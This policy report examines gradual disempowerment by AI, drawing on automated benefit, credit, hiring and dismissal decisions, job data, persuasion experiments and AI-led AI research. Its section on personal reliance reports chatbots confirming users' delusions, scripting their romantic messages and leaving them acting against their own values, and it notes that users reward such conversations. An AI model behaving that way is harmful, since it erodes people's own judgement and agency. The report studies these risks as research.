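Australia's Robodebt scheme came close to leaving the decision to software. From 2015 the government used it to find people who had been overpaid benefits. The search went back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered whole years, so the software spread each person's annual income evenly over the year.

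Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The software would average her total earnings of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight across the whole year and treat her as having worked while on benefits. She would then get a bill for money she did not owe.

*Accountability and justice*, which argued for a public inquiry, estimated that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* reports a higher count of more than 440,000 people, and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims.

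In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income. The scheme had faced heavy public criticism since the end of 2016, according to a summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission's report. In 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt it had raised wholly or partly through averaging.

Measured by how much money people got back, the repair went well, though it came late. A later settlement of A$475 million brought total redress to about A$2.4 billion, as The Independent reported, most of it cancelled or refunded debts. But banning one faulty calculation does not prevent the next one. The ban also does little to stop officials from pressing ahead with a scheme they know is unlawful, which the inquiry found was the cause.

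In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and often demanded that they repay everything they had received. Officials looked at the files and made the decisions, but a computer model had selected which applications they should treat as suspect and check. The model counted foreign nationality as a sign of risk.

The Dutch government responded mainly with compensation. About 69,000 people applied, and the government recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026), a government update. By early 2026 it had assessed every recognised victim, and they had received just over €40,000 each on average. The government set aside €11.7 billion for the whole operation, according to ANP's *Alle aanmeldingen gedupeerden toeslagenschandaal beoordeeld*.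 Parents with larger losses, such as a house or a job, had to apply again. About 9,000 of them were waiting for a committee that would have needed another 15 years to reach them all, so the government asked them to choose a faster route.

The compensation may have gone wrong too. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. It also reported that senior officials and politicians had ignored repeated warnings, and that the extra cases delayed help for the real victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises the findings, which are based on internal documents and accounts from seven people closely involved in the assessments. If the sources are right, nearly half of the recognised victims did not qualify. People made these mistakes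 while repairing the damage from an earlier system, so having people make the decisions does not guarantee good ones.

Compensation also leaves the benefits system as complicated as before. Payments depend on income, so a mid-year pay rise can leave a family owing money. The authorities still made 576,000 large demands for repayment in 2024, according to Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Kabinet* (2026), a report on the government's answers to parliament. The government now plans to pay childcare providers directly. This would do more than any review rule because nobody would have to calculate each family's entitlement.

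### Credit

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a specific law allows it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

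The word "solely" left a gap when one company calculated a score and another made the decision. The German credit agency SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether people will repay, and banks use the scores when they decide on loans. When a woman who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had arrived at her score, the agency described its method only in general terms and pointed out that its customers made the decisions. A bank could then reply that one of its employees had decided, so neither company would have to answer for an automated decision.

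The EU's Court of Justice closed much of this gap in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a looser wording of Article 22, which would let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if an employee could have made it instead.

Credit is the hardest of the four domains to judge by results. The regulation does not oblige lenders to publish how many refusals people contest or how often they win, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the right helps many people. A borrower also has to know that a score was decisive before she can object to it. If she gets a human review, the employee may look at the same score and reach the same decision.

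The right also does nothing to preserve lending skills. A bank could handle every objection correctly with a small complaints team and still employ nobody who could judge a loan without a score.

### Hiring

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses such software to screen candidates must pay for an independent audit every year, post the results, and tell candidates that it uses the software.

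The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If the software selects 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio is 0.6. American employers usually try to stay above 0.8, because a lower ratio suggests discrimination under a federal rule of thumb. But the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer could report 0.6 and still comply with it.

Few employers reported anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 posted audits and 13 notices to candidates. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a similar count of only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

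The employers without audits may not have broken the law. It applies only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule a human conclusion. If two companies use identical software, only one may need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. A missing audit might mean that a company uses no such software, that it thinks it is exempt or that it is ignoring the law. Researchers could therefore count the employers that complied but not those that failed to, and *Null Compliance* takes its title from this uncertainty.

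The law also gives employers a reason not to publish an audit. The city can fine them up to $1,500 a day for a violation, or about $547,500 over a year, but a published audit showing bias could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The software may be mostly fair, or companies with bad results may have decided the law did not cover them.

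Enforcement was weak as well. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of the law up to June 2025. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the city's consumer and worker protection department reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. When they made test complaints to the city's hotline, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department.

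The department accepted most of the recommendations. By November 2026 it had a more aggressive commissioner and more money and staff, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), which describes the department's enforcement in general. It is too early to tell whether these changes will affect employers who use hiring software.

Illinois has fixed one of the weaknesses by regulating outcomes, whereas New York requires only a report. Since January 2026, Illinois employers violate civil rights law if they use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group (National Law Review, *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026).

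Both laws concern discrimination, so neither covers an applicant rejected by software for an arbitrary reason that affects all groups equally. For example, a program might mark down any CV with two columns because it cannot read that layout. A bias audit would probably miss this, and a recruiter who never sees the rejected applications would too.

### Dismissal

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the No Robo Bosses Act, which prohibits letting software fire people without human review. It was the first law of its kind in the United States, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney. Unions sponsored the act, and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of the costs and penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor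 signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* explains that the law bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies primarily on one, a person has to corroborate the decision. If the reviewer cannot do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employer must also give the worker written notice afterwards, and the worker can ask for a description of the data behind the decision.

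National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives an example of how the review of an automated decision should work. Software reads a worker's timecards and flags her as chronically absent. A reviewer opens her personnel file and sees that she was on protected leave, so the employer has to drop the case.

The reviewer in this example caught the mistake by checking information the software had not used. But the law also allows a reviewer to corroborate a decision with the same data that produced it. A reviewer who checked only the timecards would see that the worker had been away for weeks and would uphold the mistaken decision.

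The law also does not define "primarily", so an employer might claim that the software was one consideration among several and needed neither corroboration nor a notice. New York's experience suggests that some employers will read the definition to suit themselves, and the courts will probably have to settle what it means.

The law covers less than its supporters first wanted. HR Dive reported that Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025 because he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for even the most innocuous tools. That bill would have covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, and independent contractors as well as employees, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Under the 2026 law, a manager has to be involved before software fires a warehouse employee, but the software could give her worse shifts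 until she leaves.

There are no results yet. Most legal summaries give 1 July 2027 as the starting date, though one gives 1 January. The notices go to individual workers, so it will be hard to find out how often reviewers overturn the software's decisions unless someone collects the figures.

### Does human review work?

All four domains rely on a person to notice when the software is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies make matters worse by giving governments an excuse to adopt faulty software and someone to blame when it fails. Green wanted agencies to show that human oversight works in a particular case before relying on it.

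A later experiment on hiring supports the first part of his argument. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between equally qualified job candidates of different races. When the participants had no AI advice, or advice without a racial preference, they chose all groups at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90 percent of the time, although they were free to disagree. But they were not hiring for a real workplace, and a recruiter who expected to work with the new employee might have considered the candidates more carefully.

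New York's enforcement record suggests that better procedures and expert advice may matter more than simply having a person check. City officials and state auditors read the same 32 audits, and the auditors found far more problems. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller blamed the officials' failure to use their own formal workbook or consult the city's technology office. The comparison is not entirely fair, however, because the auditors' job was to find what the officials had missed.

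Good reviewers also need superiors who listen to them. In Australia and later in the Netherlands, people inside the government knew something was wrong, but their superiors carried on. A more attentive junior official would not have stopped Robodebt if ministers were determined to collect the money.

The EU's AI Act sets a higher standard than most of these rules. It treats the use of AI for public benefits, credit scoring, hiring and dismissal as high-risk. Organisations using these systems will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and developers will have to design the systems so that people can override them and understand their limits. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that year delayed them to 2 December 2027 for these uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.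 Until then, there will be little evidence from Europe on whether the higher standard works.

### How 100 percent review can leave 4,000 errors

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a benefits office uses software to make 100,000 decisions a year, and 5 percent of them are wrong. An official reviews every decision but catches only a fifth of the errors, so 4,000 wrong decisions still go through each year. The share of decisions reviewed is therefore a poor measure of control.

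The officials correct 1,000 of the 5,000 wrong decisions and miss the other 4,000. The office can truthfully report that a human reviewed all of its decisions, even though 4 percent of them are still wrong.

The officials might also make new mistakes. If they overturn just 1 percent of the 95,000 correct decisions, they add 950 errors. The total is then 4,950, so the effort has removed only 50 errors.

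Suppose each review takes two minutes. The office then spends about 3,300 hours a year on reviews, roughly the work of two full-time employees. It could instead spend the same time on 10,000 files at 20 minutes each. The table compares what might happen, assuming that officials catch 80 percent of the errors in files they review for 20 minutes.

| What the officials do | Share reviewed | Errors caught | New errors | Errors left |
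|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0% | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Spend 2 minutes on every file | 100% | 1,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| The same, but overturn 1% of correct decisions | 100% | 1,000 | 950 | 4,950 |
| Spend 20 minutes on 10,000 files that contain half the errors | 10% | 2,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Spend 20 minutes on 10,000 files picked at random | 10% | 400 | 0 | 4,600 |

Reviewing a tenth of the files gives the best result, as long as the office can tell which ones are likely to be wrong. If it cannot, slow reviews do worse than quick ones, because officials spend most of their time on files with nothing wrong in them. A law requiring an official to review every decision would rule out the best option in the table.

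The Dutch authorities also concentrated on applications that looked risky, but the model they used to assess risk was biased. An office that selects files by apparent risk would also need to check some at random to find out what its selection misses.

It also needs to know how many errors are left, which the reviewers cannot report because they missed them. It could pick 1,000 finished cases at random and have experienced officials decide them again, without seeing the software's answer or the first reviewer's. If 4 percent of the decisions are wrong, the officials should find about 40 errors. The estimate would be rough, because experienced officials make mistakes too, but it would be a much better measure of the quality of the decisions than the 100 percent figure.

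### Which domains pass the five tests?

The four domains do unevenly on the five tests for whether a part of a problem can be handled separately.

| Domain | Agreement on the harm | Measurement | Power to act | Links to other problems | Undoing mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Strong on false debts | Good, but late | Strong, though the government may be the culprit | Tax data and debt collectors | Money, yes; a lost home, hardly |
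| Credit | Partial | Poor | Courts and data protection authorities | Many lenders use the same scores | Usually possible |
| Hiring | Strong on discrimination | Poor | Weak so far in New York | Many employers use the same software | Hard once someone else has the job |
| Dismissal | Strong on the need for a human, less on the cost | Unknown | Strong in California from 2027 | Shifts, pay and contract work | Possible if the worker gets the job back |

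Controlling automated decisions one domain at a time works best for benefits, partly because a false debt is an exact sum that a government can cancel. It works worst for hiring, where the city relied on complaints from rejected applicants, who rarely know why they were rejected.

Robodebt shows how the links between domains can cause harm. The tax office's annual income figures were good enough for calculating taxes, but they produced false debts when another department used them to calculate fortnightly benefits. A regulator looking only at taxes would have found nothing wrong, and one looking only at benefits might not have known how the tax office recorded income.

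A person can also be subject to several of these systems in turn. Suppose software wrongly flags a man for absence and he loses his job. He falls behind on his loan, his credit score drops, and a landlord who checks the score turns him down. Each later decision may be correct given the facts the software has. Even if he eventually wins his case against the employer, nobody is obliged to trace the damage through the other systems.

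These links are mostly slow enough to manage. A credit agency can correct a score within weeks if someone reports the mistake, so regulators could deal with much of the problem by making each organisation pass on corrections. Separate rules for each domain therefore seem reasonable for protecting individuals. They would work less well if a few companies supplied the software for all four domains, because the same fault could then appear in all of them at once.

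### Could the office still decide without the software?

Every rule so far protects people from bad decisions. Gradual disempowerment is also about whether institutions keep the ability to decide things for themselves, and a rule can prevent bad decisions while that ability declines. For example, the benefits office might improve its software until only 1 percent of its decisions are wrong. Claimants would be better off, but officials would see so few errors that they might stop looking for them, and new recruits would never learn to assess a claim on their own.

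Some loss of skill is harmless. No one expects a tax office to keep staff who can do long division quickly, because calculators are reliable and anyone can check the answer. Deciding whether a family qualifies for help is different, because the rules change, the cases vary and people disagree about what is fair. If no one in the office can make these decisions without the software, no one there can tell when it starts making them badly, and ministers cannot easily change supplier or return to making the decisions without software.

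The Dutch case suggests how hard going back can be. After the scandal, the benefits service halted its intensive checks in 2020 and did not begin to restart them, in phases, until 2025, according to Accountancy Vanmorgen. It therefore went about five years without a full replacement for its discredited method. The government could not say how much money it was losing to fraud and error. The delay may have had more to do with political caution than with lost skill.

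An institution also has to know where it uses AI before it can judge how much it depends on AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reported that New York City was still relying on its agencies to report their own tools when state auditors looked at its handling of AI. The city replied that its latest annual report had listed a record number of tools. That is useful progress, but a list doesn't show whether anyone could do the work if a tool failed.

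The random sample of 1,000 cases would help to answer that question too, because the officials who decide those cases from scratch work without the software. The office could record how long they take, how often they agree with one another and how many staff can take part. If the same three people close to retirement did it every year, the office would know that it was losing the ability to decide cases without the software, however few errors they found. At 20 minutes a case, the test would take about 330 hours, a tenth of the time the office already spends on reviews.

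Neither Article 22 nor the New York and California laws require a test like this. Employers and banks would have little reason to run one voluntarily, since they would pay for it while society got most of the benefit of keeping human judgement. Public offices are a better place to start, because a legislature can make the test a condition of their budgets.

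## Which other parts of gradual disempowerment can be measured and acted on?

A benefits office that can still decide cases without its software preserves one part of human influence. Gradual disempowerment also involves people's jobs, their reliance on AI for personal decisions, the persuasion they encounter, the development of AI, and governments' dependence on it. Researchers have good data on some of these parts and almost none on others, and the parts with the best data are not always the ones people can act on.

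### Work and income

Payroll records give the most up-to-date picture of jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month in data from the payroll company ADP. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI language models could do and divided them into five groups, from least to most exposed.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. The gap arose because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, base pay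 hardly differed, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent.

The main weakness is that the figure does not show what caused the gap. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) points to remote work, which makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning. The jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development, are largely the ones people can do from home. The study covers 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Taken separately, AI and remote work each seemed to explain a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires going to juniors. In a combined analysis, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often could not be distinguished from zero.

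The timing also counts against AI as the only cause. Forked Lightning's newsletter article *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. It also suggests that remote work may have made it easier for AI to take on routine office work by putting that work into a form machines could read. In that case, the two causes are hard to separate even in principle. Entry-level hires fell in all four countries, by 14 to 29 percent, according to Fortune (2026).

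Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the remote-work explanation on their own data. The estimated gap between the most and least exposed groups shrank only from 18 percentage points to 15. They also found a gap in jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller. Adjusting for education had a larger effect, cutting the gap to 9 points. This result is hard to interpret because AI may be best at what people learn in college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

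The gap nearly disappears in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 13 points in the payroll sample but 2 in the American Community Survey, which is small enough to be due to chance. The payroll sample has too many large companies and too many exposed jobs to represent the whole country. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them. AI probably accounts for some of the gap, but nobody yet knows how much.

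Governments and employers can act without settling the cause. A subsidy for first jobs would help a 23-year-old accountant whether her prospective employer had bought AI or moved its managers to remote work. The cause matters more for the outlook and for later policy. Lambert and Schindler are fairly optimistic because companies can learn to train people remotely, but they say that more drastic policies would be needed if AI were the cause.

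### Personal reliance on AI

People can also lose influence over their own lives by letting AI decide for them. In *Who's in Charge*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from about a week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written the original argument about gradual disempowerment.

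They looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. For example, some users asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages, and Claude supplied the emojis and told them how many hours to wait before replying.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might confirm a delusion, made up 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would still have 76,000 such cases a day. In 0.048 percent of conversations, the user showed signs of having actually adopted a false belief, and in 0.018 percent, signs of having acted against their own values. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential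 for harm, compared with under 1 percent of those on software.

The problem seems to have grown between late 2024 and late 2025. However, the trend comes from conversations that users chose to rate, so it may partly reflect a change in who gives ratings. The AI classifier is also fairly rough. In tests, more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels.

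A bigger limitation is that the study examined each conversation separately, so it could not track someone who asked for a little more help each month until she no longer made decisions alone. It also does not count lost skills as disempowerment unless people need those skills to see the world accurately and act on their values. The study covers only Claude.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) compared companies by putting the same 3,000 simulated requests to 25 AI models. The requests tested six behaviours, including whether a model asks clarifying questions and whether it leaves important decisions to the user. Average scores on the six behaviours ranged from 24 to 42 percent. On leaving important decisions to the user, Anthropic's models averaged 59.5 percent and xAI's 17.8 percent. Newer models did not always score higher. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90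 percent for turning down close personal or professional relationships with users, while Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 percent.

Each test consists of one message and one reply, so it misses slow changes too. AI also wrote the requests and marked the answers. When 468 people marked a sample of the answers, they disagreed a great deal, which suggests that the difficulty lies partly in the idea of agency itself. Sturgeon and colleagues say that developers should not treat the scores as targets. A model that always asked a clarifying question would score well on one of the six behaviours but annoy users who had already thought the matter through.

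AI developers can act most directly, by retraining their models, but their incentives are poor. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with disempowering potential, so a developer that fixed the problem might disappoint its customers. A regulator could require all large developers to run the same analysis and publish the results. This would be quite easy to arrange, because Sharma and colleagues have released their classifier instructions.

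### Persuasion and culture

The best evidence on persuasion comes from experiments by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on opinions, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

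Ordinary people moved opinions 4.7 points more than the control chat did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points more than the control after choosing the topics and spending about eight hours on paid research. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group. AI also raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

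AI won largely by writing more and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When limited to human length and speed, AI tied with debaters who had practised against it.

These results are unusually strong because participants were randomly assigned to conversation partners. They show what AI can do in a text conversation, but not how often it changes minds in ordinary life. If both sides in a referendum used equally good AI, much of the effect might cancel out. Culture also includes much more than opinions about policy. The experiments cannot show whether a generation that grows up with AI-written stories and AI friends will want different things, and no comparably good measure does.

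Election authorities could use the finding about speed to cap the length and pace of AI messages in political campaigns, and researchers could test such a cap before it became law. A covert foreign operation would ignore it, though, and voters who wanted more information might reasonably object. Platforms and messaging companies could enforce a cap more widely, but only if they could tell which messages came from AI.

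### AI development itself

If AI takes over the work of building AI, people may lose influence over the technology that drives all the other changes. Anthropic publishes the most direct measure of this shift. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

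The company had its own models make the ratings. The ratings could be wrong in either direction, and outsiders cannot check them without seeing the work. "Leads" is also a matter of judgement. If a researcher proposes an experiment in one sentence and Claude plans and runs it, reasonable people could disagree about which of them led it.

An earlier attempt to measure this with a survey also had problems. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, reviewed how Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. The review does not cover the September index, but it shows why outside checks are useful.

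Anthropic points out in *When AI builds itself* that public tests measure what models can do, but not how much those models speed up AI development inside a company. Public tests therefore cannot replace company data, and Anthropic holds most of the evidence about how much AI speeds up its own work. The same is presumably true of its rivals.

Human review of AI-written code might be a better thing to watch. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that checking the code has become the bottleneck now that Claude writes so much of it. Review is also where people still decide what goes into the next model, and a company in a hurry has an obvious reason to speed it up by checking less. As with reviews of benefit decisions, it would be useful to measure how many serious faults the reviewers miss.

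Anthropic could slow down by itself, but it argues that a pause by one company would mostly change who leads. It wants developers in several countries to be able to slow or pause together and verify that the others have done so, but no arrangement for this exists.

### Government's dependence on AI

The usual way to track government use of AI is a public register in which each agency lists its tools, as in New York City's annual report. A longer list could mean that agencies are using more AI or that they are reporting it more honestly.

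Even a complete register would show only how many AI tools an agency uses, not how much it depends on them. If one agency lists 40 programs that check spelling and book meeting rooms, and another lists one that ranks every housing application, the first looks far more reliant on AI, even though it could switch off all 40 with little trouble.

Registers also tend to miss informal use. Sharma and colleagues mention reports that British members of parliament appear to use AI assistants to write speeches. A list of software that ministries have bought would not include a chatbot that a politician uses privately, even if it shaped what she said about the budget.

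Governments can do a lot to improve this measure because they run the offices. A legislature could require each entry to state how many decisions a tool affects, which company supplies it and how long the office could work without it. It could have auditors test the last answer by switching the tool off for a day. The benefits office's annual exercise, in which officials decide a random sample of cases without software, would serve the same purpose.

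A register would still not show how much the government needs its citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented. Finance ministries already know what share of government revenue comes from taxes on wages, so they could publish it every year at almost no cost.

### The six parts compared

The table applies the five tests for a separate subproblem to these five parts and to automated decisions. The ratings are judgements made for this report, not findings from the studies.

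| Part | Agreement on the harm | Measurement | Power to act | Links to other parts | Undoing mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions | Strong on clear errors | Good for benefits, poor for hiring | Strong in benefits, uneven elsewhere | Moderate and mostly slow | Often possible |
| Work and income | Fairly strong | Good, but the cause is disputed | Moderate | Strong but slow | Easy for a subsidy, hard for a missed start |
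| Personal reliance | Partial | Fair, mostly from one company | Strong for developers, weak for others | Moderate and probably slow | Mostly possible |
| Persuasion and culture | Weak | Good in experiments, poor for culture | Weak | Strong and sometimes fast | Hard after a vote |
| AI development | Weak | Poor | Weak without joint action | Very strong and fast | Hard once rivals are ahead |
| Government's dependence | Weak so far | Poor | Strong | Strong but mostly slow | Possible while skilled staff remain |

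Agreement that there is a problem is strongest where someone suffers an obvious loss, such as a false debt or a long search for a first job. Most people would object to a chatbot that confirms a delusion, but many like having a chatbot write their messages. People whom AI persuaded by giving them more information may feel that it helped them. Developers regard faster AI research as progress. Few voters mind a ministry that uses AI well, and the rest may start to mind only when the ministry cannot stop using it.

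The links differ in speed as well as strength. Lost wages reduce spending and tax revenue, but the gap in young people's employment took more than three years to reach 19 percent, which gives a labour ministry time to respond. A government's dependence on AI also builds over years as staff retire. People's personal reliance on AI affects the other parts mainly by changing what they believe and how they do their jobs. Persuasion could change an election result in a few weeks, and the winners would then make policy on everything else. AI development has the strongest links because a better model can replace more workers, argue more persuasively and run more of a ministry.

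Some mistakes are easier to reverse than others. A developer can usually correct a model that encourages too much reliance, and a ministry can drop a tool as long as it has people who remember how to work without it. A government can cancel a badly designed job subsidy, but it cannot give people back the years in which they should have started their careers. A referendum is hard to rerun, and a country that wrongly held back its own developers might not catch up with its rivals.

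### Measuring is not the same as governing

The best-measured parts are often not the ones that an authority has the power to act on. Of the six parts, persuasion has the best experiments, but no authority could control most of the persuasion that people encounter online. Government's dependence on AI is among the worst measured, yet a legislature could start to limit it with its next budget.

Officials who want to show progress will be drawn to problems that are already measured. They might set up a programme on youth employment and ignore their ministries' own dependence on AI. It would be more useful to improve measures of problems that someone already has the power to act on. Government's dependence therefore deserves more attention than it gets. Another experiment on persuasion would be interesting, but it would not give an election authority any more control over foreign chatbots.

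AI development is hard both to measure and to act on. It also has the strongest links to the other parts, so these difficulties are a reason to build the missing institutions rather than leave AI development until last. Requiring developers to let outsiders check their figures would be a sensible start, because any agreement to slow development would need the same checks.

### Do these measures capture influence?

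People have influence over an outcome if it would have been different had they wanted something else. None of the measures tests this directly for society as a whole.

Employment is at best a sign of influence. Retired people have no jobs, but politicians work hard for their votes. People can also lose power while keeping their jobs, for example if a company keeps all its managers and pays them well to approve whatever its software recommends. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a similar outcome for a whole economy, which it calls relative disempowerment. Growth is rapid and people stay prosperous through shares or state payments, so income statistics would look excellent, but people have less and less say over what the economy produces.

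Falling employment could still be an early sign that governments need people less, even if voters have lost nothing yet. The example of retired people offers limited reassurance, because they have always voted in countries that depended on other people's work. Their influence might not last in a country where hardly anyone worked.

Measures of personal reliance cover something narrower than gradual disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues say that a person can see the world accurately and act on her own values while the world remains at odds with them. So someone who never asked a chatbot for advice could still have no influence over her government.

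The persuasion experiments come closest to measuring influence, because they compare what people believe with and without AI's arguments. But they measure AI's influence over individuals rather than people's influence over institutions. A voter whom AI has persuaded may still help decide an election.

A more direct test would be to collect cases in which most of the public wanted one thing and the companies and ministries that run AI systems wanted another, and record who got their way. If the public won less often over the years, that would be evidence that it had lost influence. The test would fail if AI had already persuaded people to want what those companies and ministries wanted, because there would be few disagreements to count and the public would appear to be getting its way.

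## What is lost when the whole is divided?

Suppose a government gives each of the six parts of gradual disempowerment to a separate body. A labour ministry watches young people's jobs, an election authority watches persuasion by AI, and so on. Each body might do its work well while people lost influence anyway, because dividing a problem can go wrong in four ways:

- **Links between the parts go unobserved.** *Gradual Disempowerment* expects companies and workers to stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace, even before it replaces anyone. If fewer people train as accountants today, the finance ministry will have fewer people in ten years who can check its software. The labour ministry might notice the fall in trainees but would have no reason to warn the finance ministry.
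- **Harm moves to where nobody measures it.** Employers have to pay social security contributions and meet safety standards for human workers, but face few equivalents for AI. A strict rule on how software may dismiss people gives a company one more reason to employ fewer of them. Unfair dismissals would fall, but so would jobs.
- **The measure replaces the goal.** In this case the harm stays where it is while the number improves. An election authority that has to report how many fake accounts it removes could delete thousands that nobody reads and miss the ten that matter.
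- **Nobody is responsible for the remainder.** The remainder is what is left of the larger problem, including the links, once each body has taken its part. Voters might lose influence through a mixture of lower wages, changed beliefs and automated ministries, while every body reported that its own part was under control.

These examples are hypothetical. But something similar happened in banking before the financial crisis of 2008, and economists have studied it closely.

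### Safe banks in an unsafe system

Before the crisis, supervisors mostly tried to keep each bank safe. Their main tool was the capital requirement, which makes a bank pay for a minimum share of its assets with its owners' money. If its loans go bad, the owners lose money before the depositors do.

Brunnermeier, Crockett and colleagues (2009) argued in *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* that this approach committed a fallacy of composition by assuming that a whole must be safe because its parts are. They pointed out that highly regulated institutions had been central to the crisis, so applying the same rules more widely would not prevent the next one.

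An example with invented numbers shows how careful banks can hurt one another. A bank owns €100 million of mortgage bonds, bought with €90 million of borrowed money and €10 million from its owners. A rule requires the owners' money to be at least 10 percent of the bank's assets. The price of the bonds then falls by 2 percent, so the bonds are worth €98 million and the owners' money shrinks to €8 million, which is too little. The bank sells €18 million of bonds and uses the money to repay some of its debt. That leaves it with €80 million of bonds and €8 million of owners' money, so it meets the rule again.

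If only one bank does this, the selling probably ends there. But if all the banks own the same bonds, they all sell at once, and the price might fall by another 2 percent. Each bank's bonds are then worth €78.4 million and its owners' share is €6.4 million, so it has to sell another €14.4 million. After two small price falls, each bank has cut its holdings from €100 million to €64 million. The latest sales will push the price down again, even though a supervisor checking one bank at a time would approve of every sale.

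### What the supervisors missed

Five years before the crisis, Borio (2003) described this blind spot in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?* Borio, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, compared a banking system to an investor's portfolio. An investor who owns shares in ten companies wants to know how much she could lose in total. If all ten are oil companies, each may look sound, but they could all collapse together. Supervising banks one by one is like checking each company separately without looking at what they have in common.

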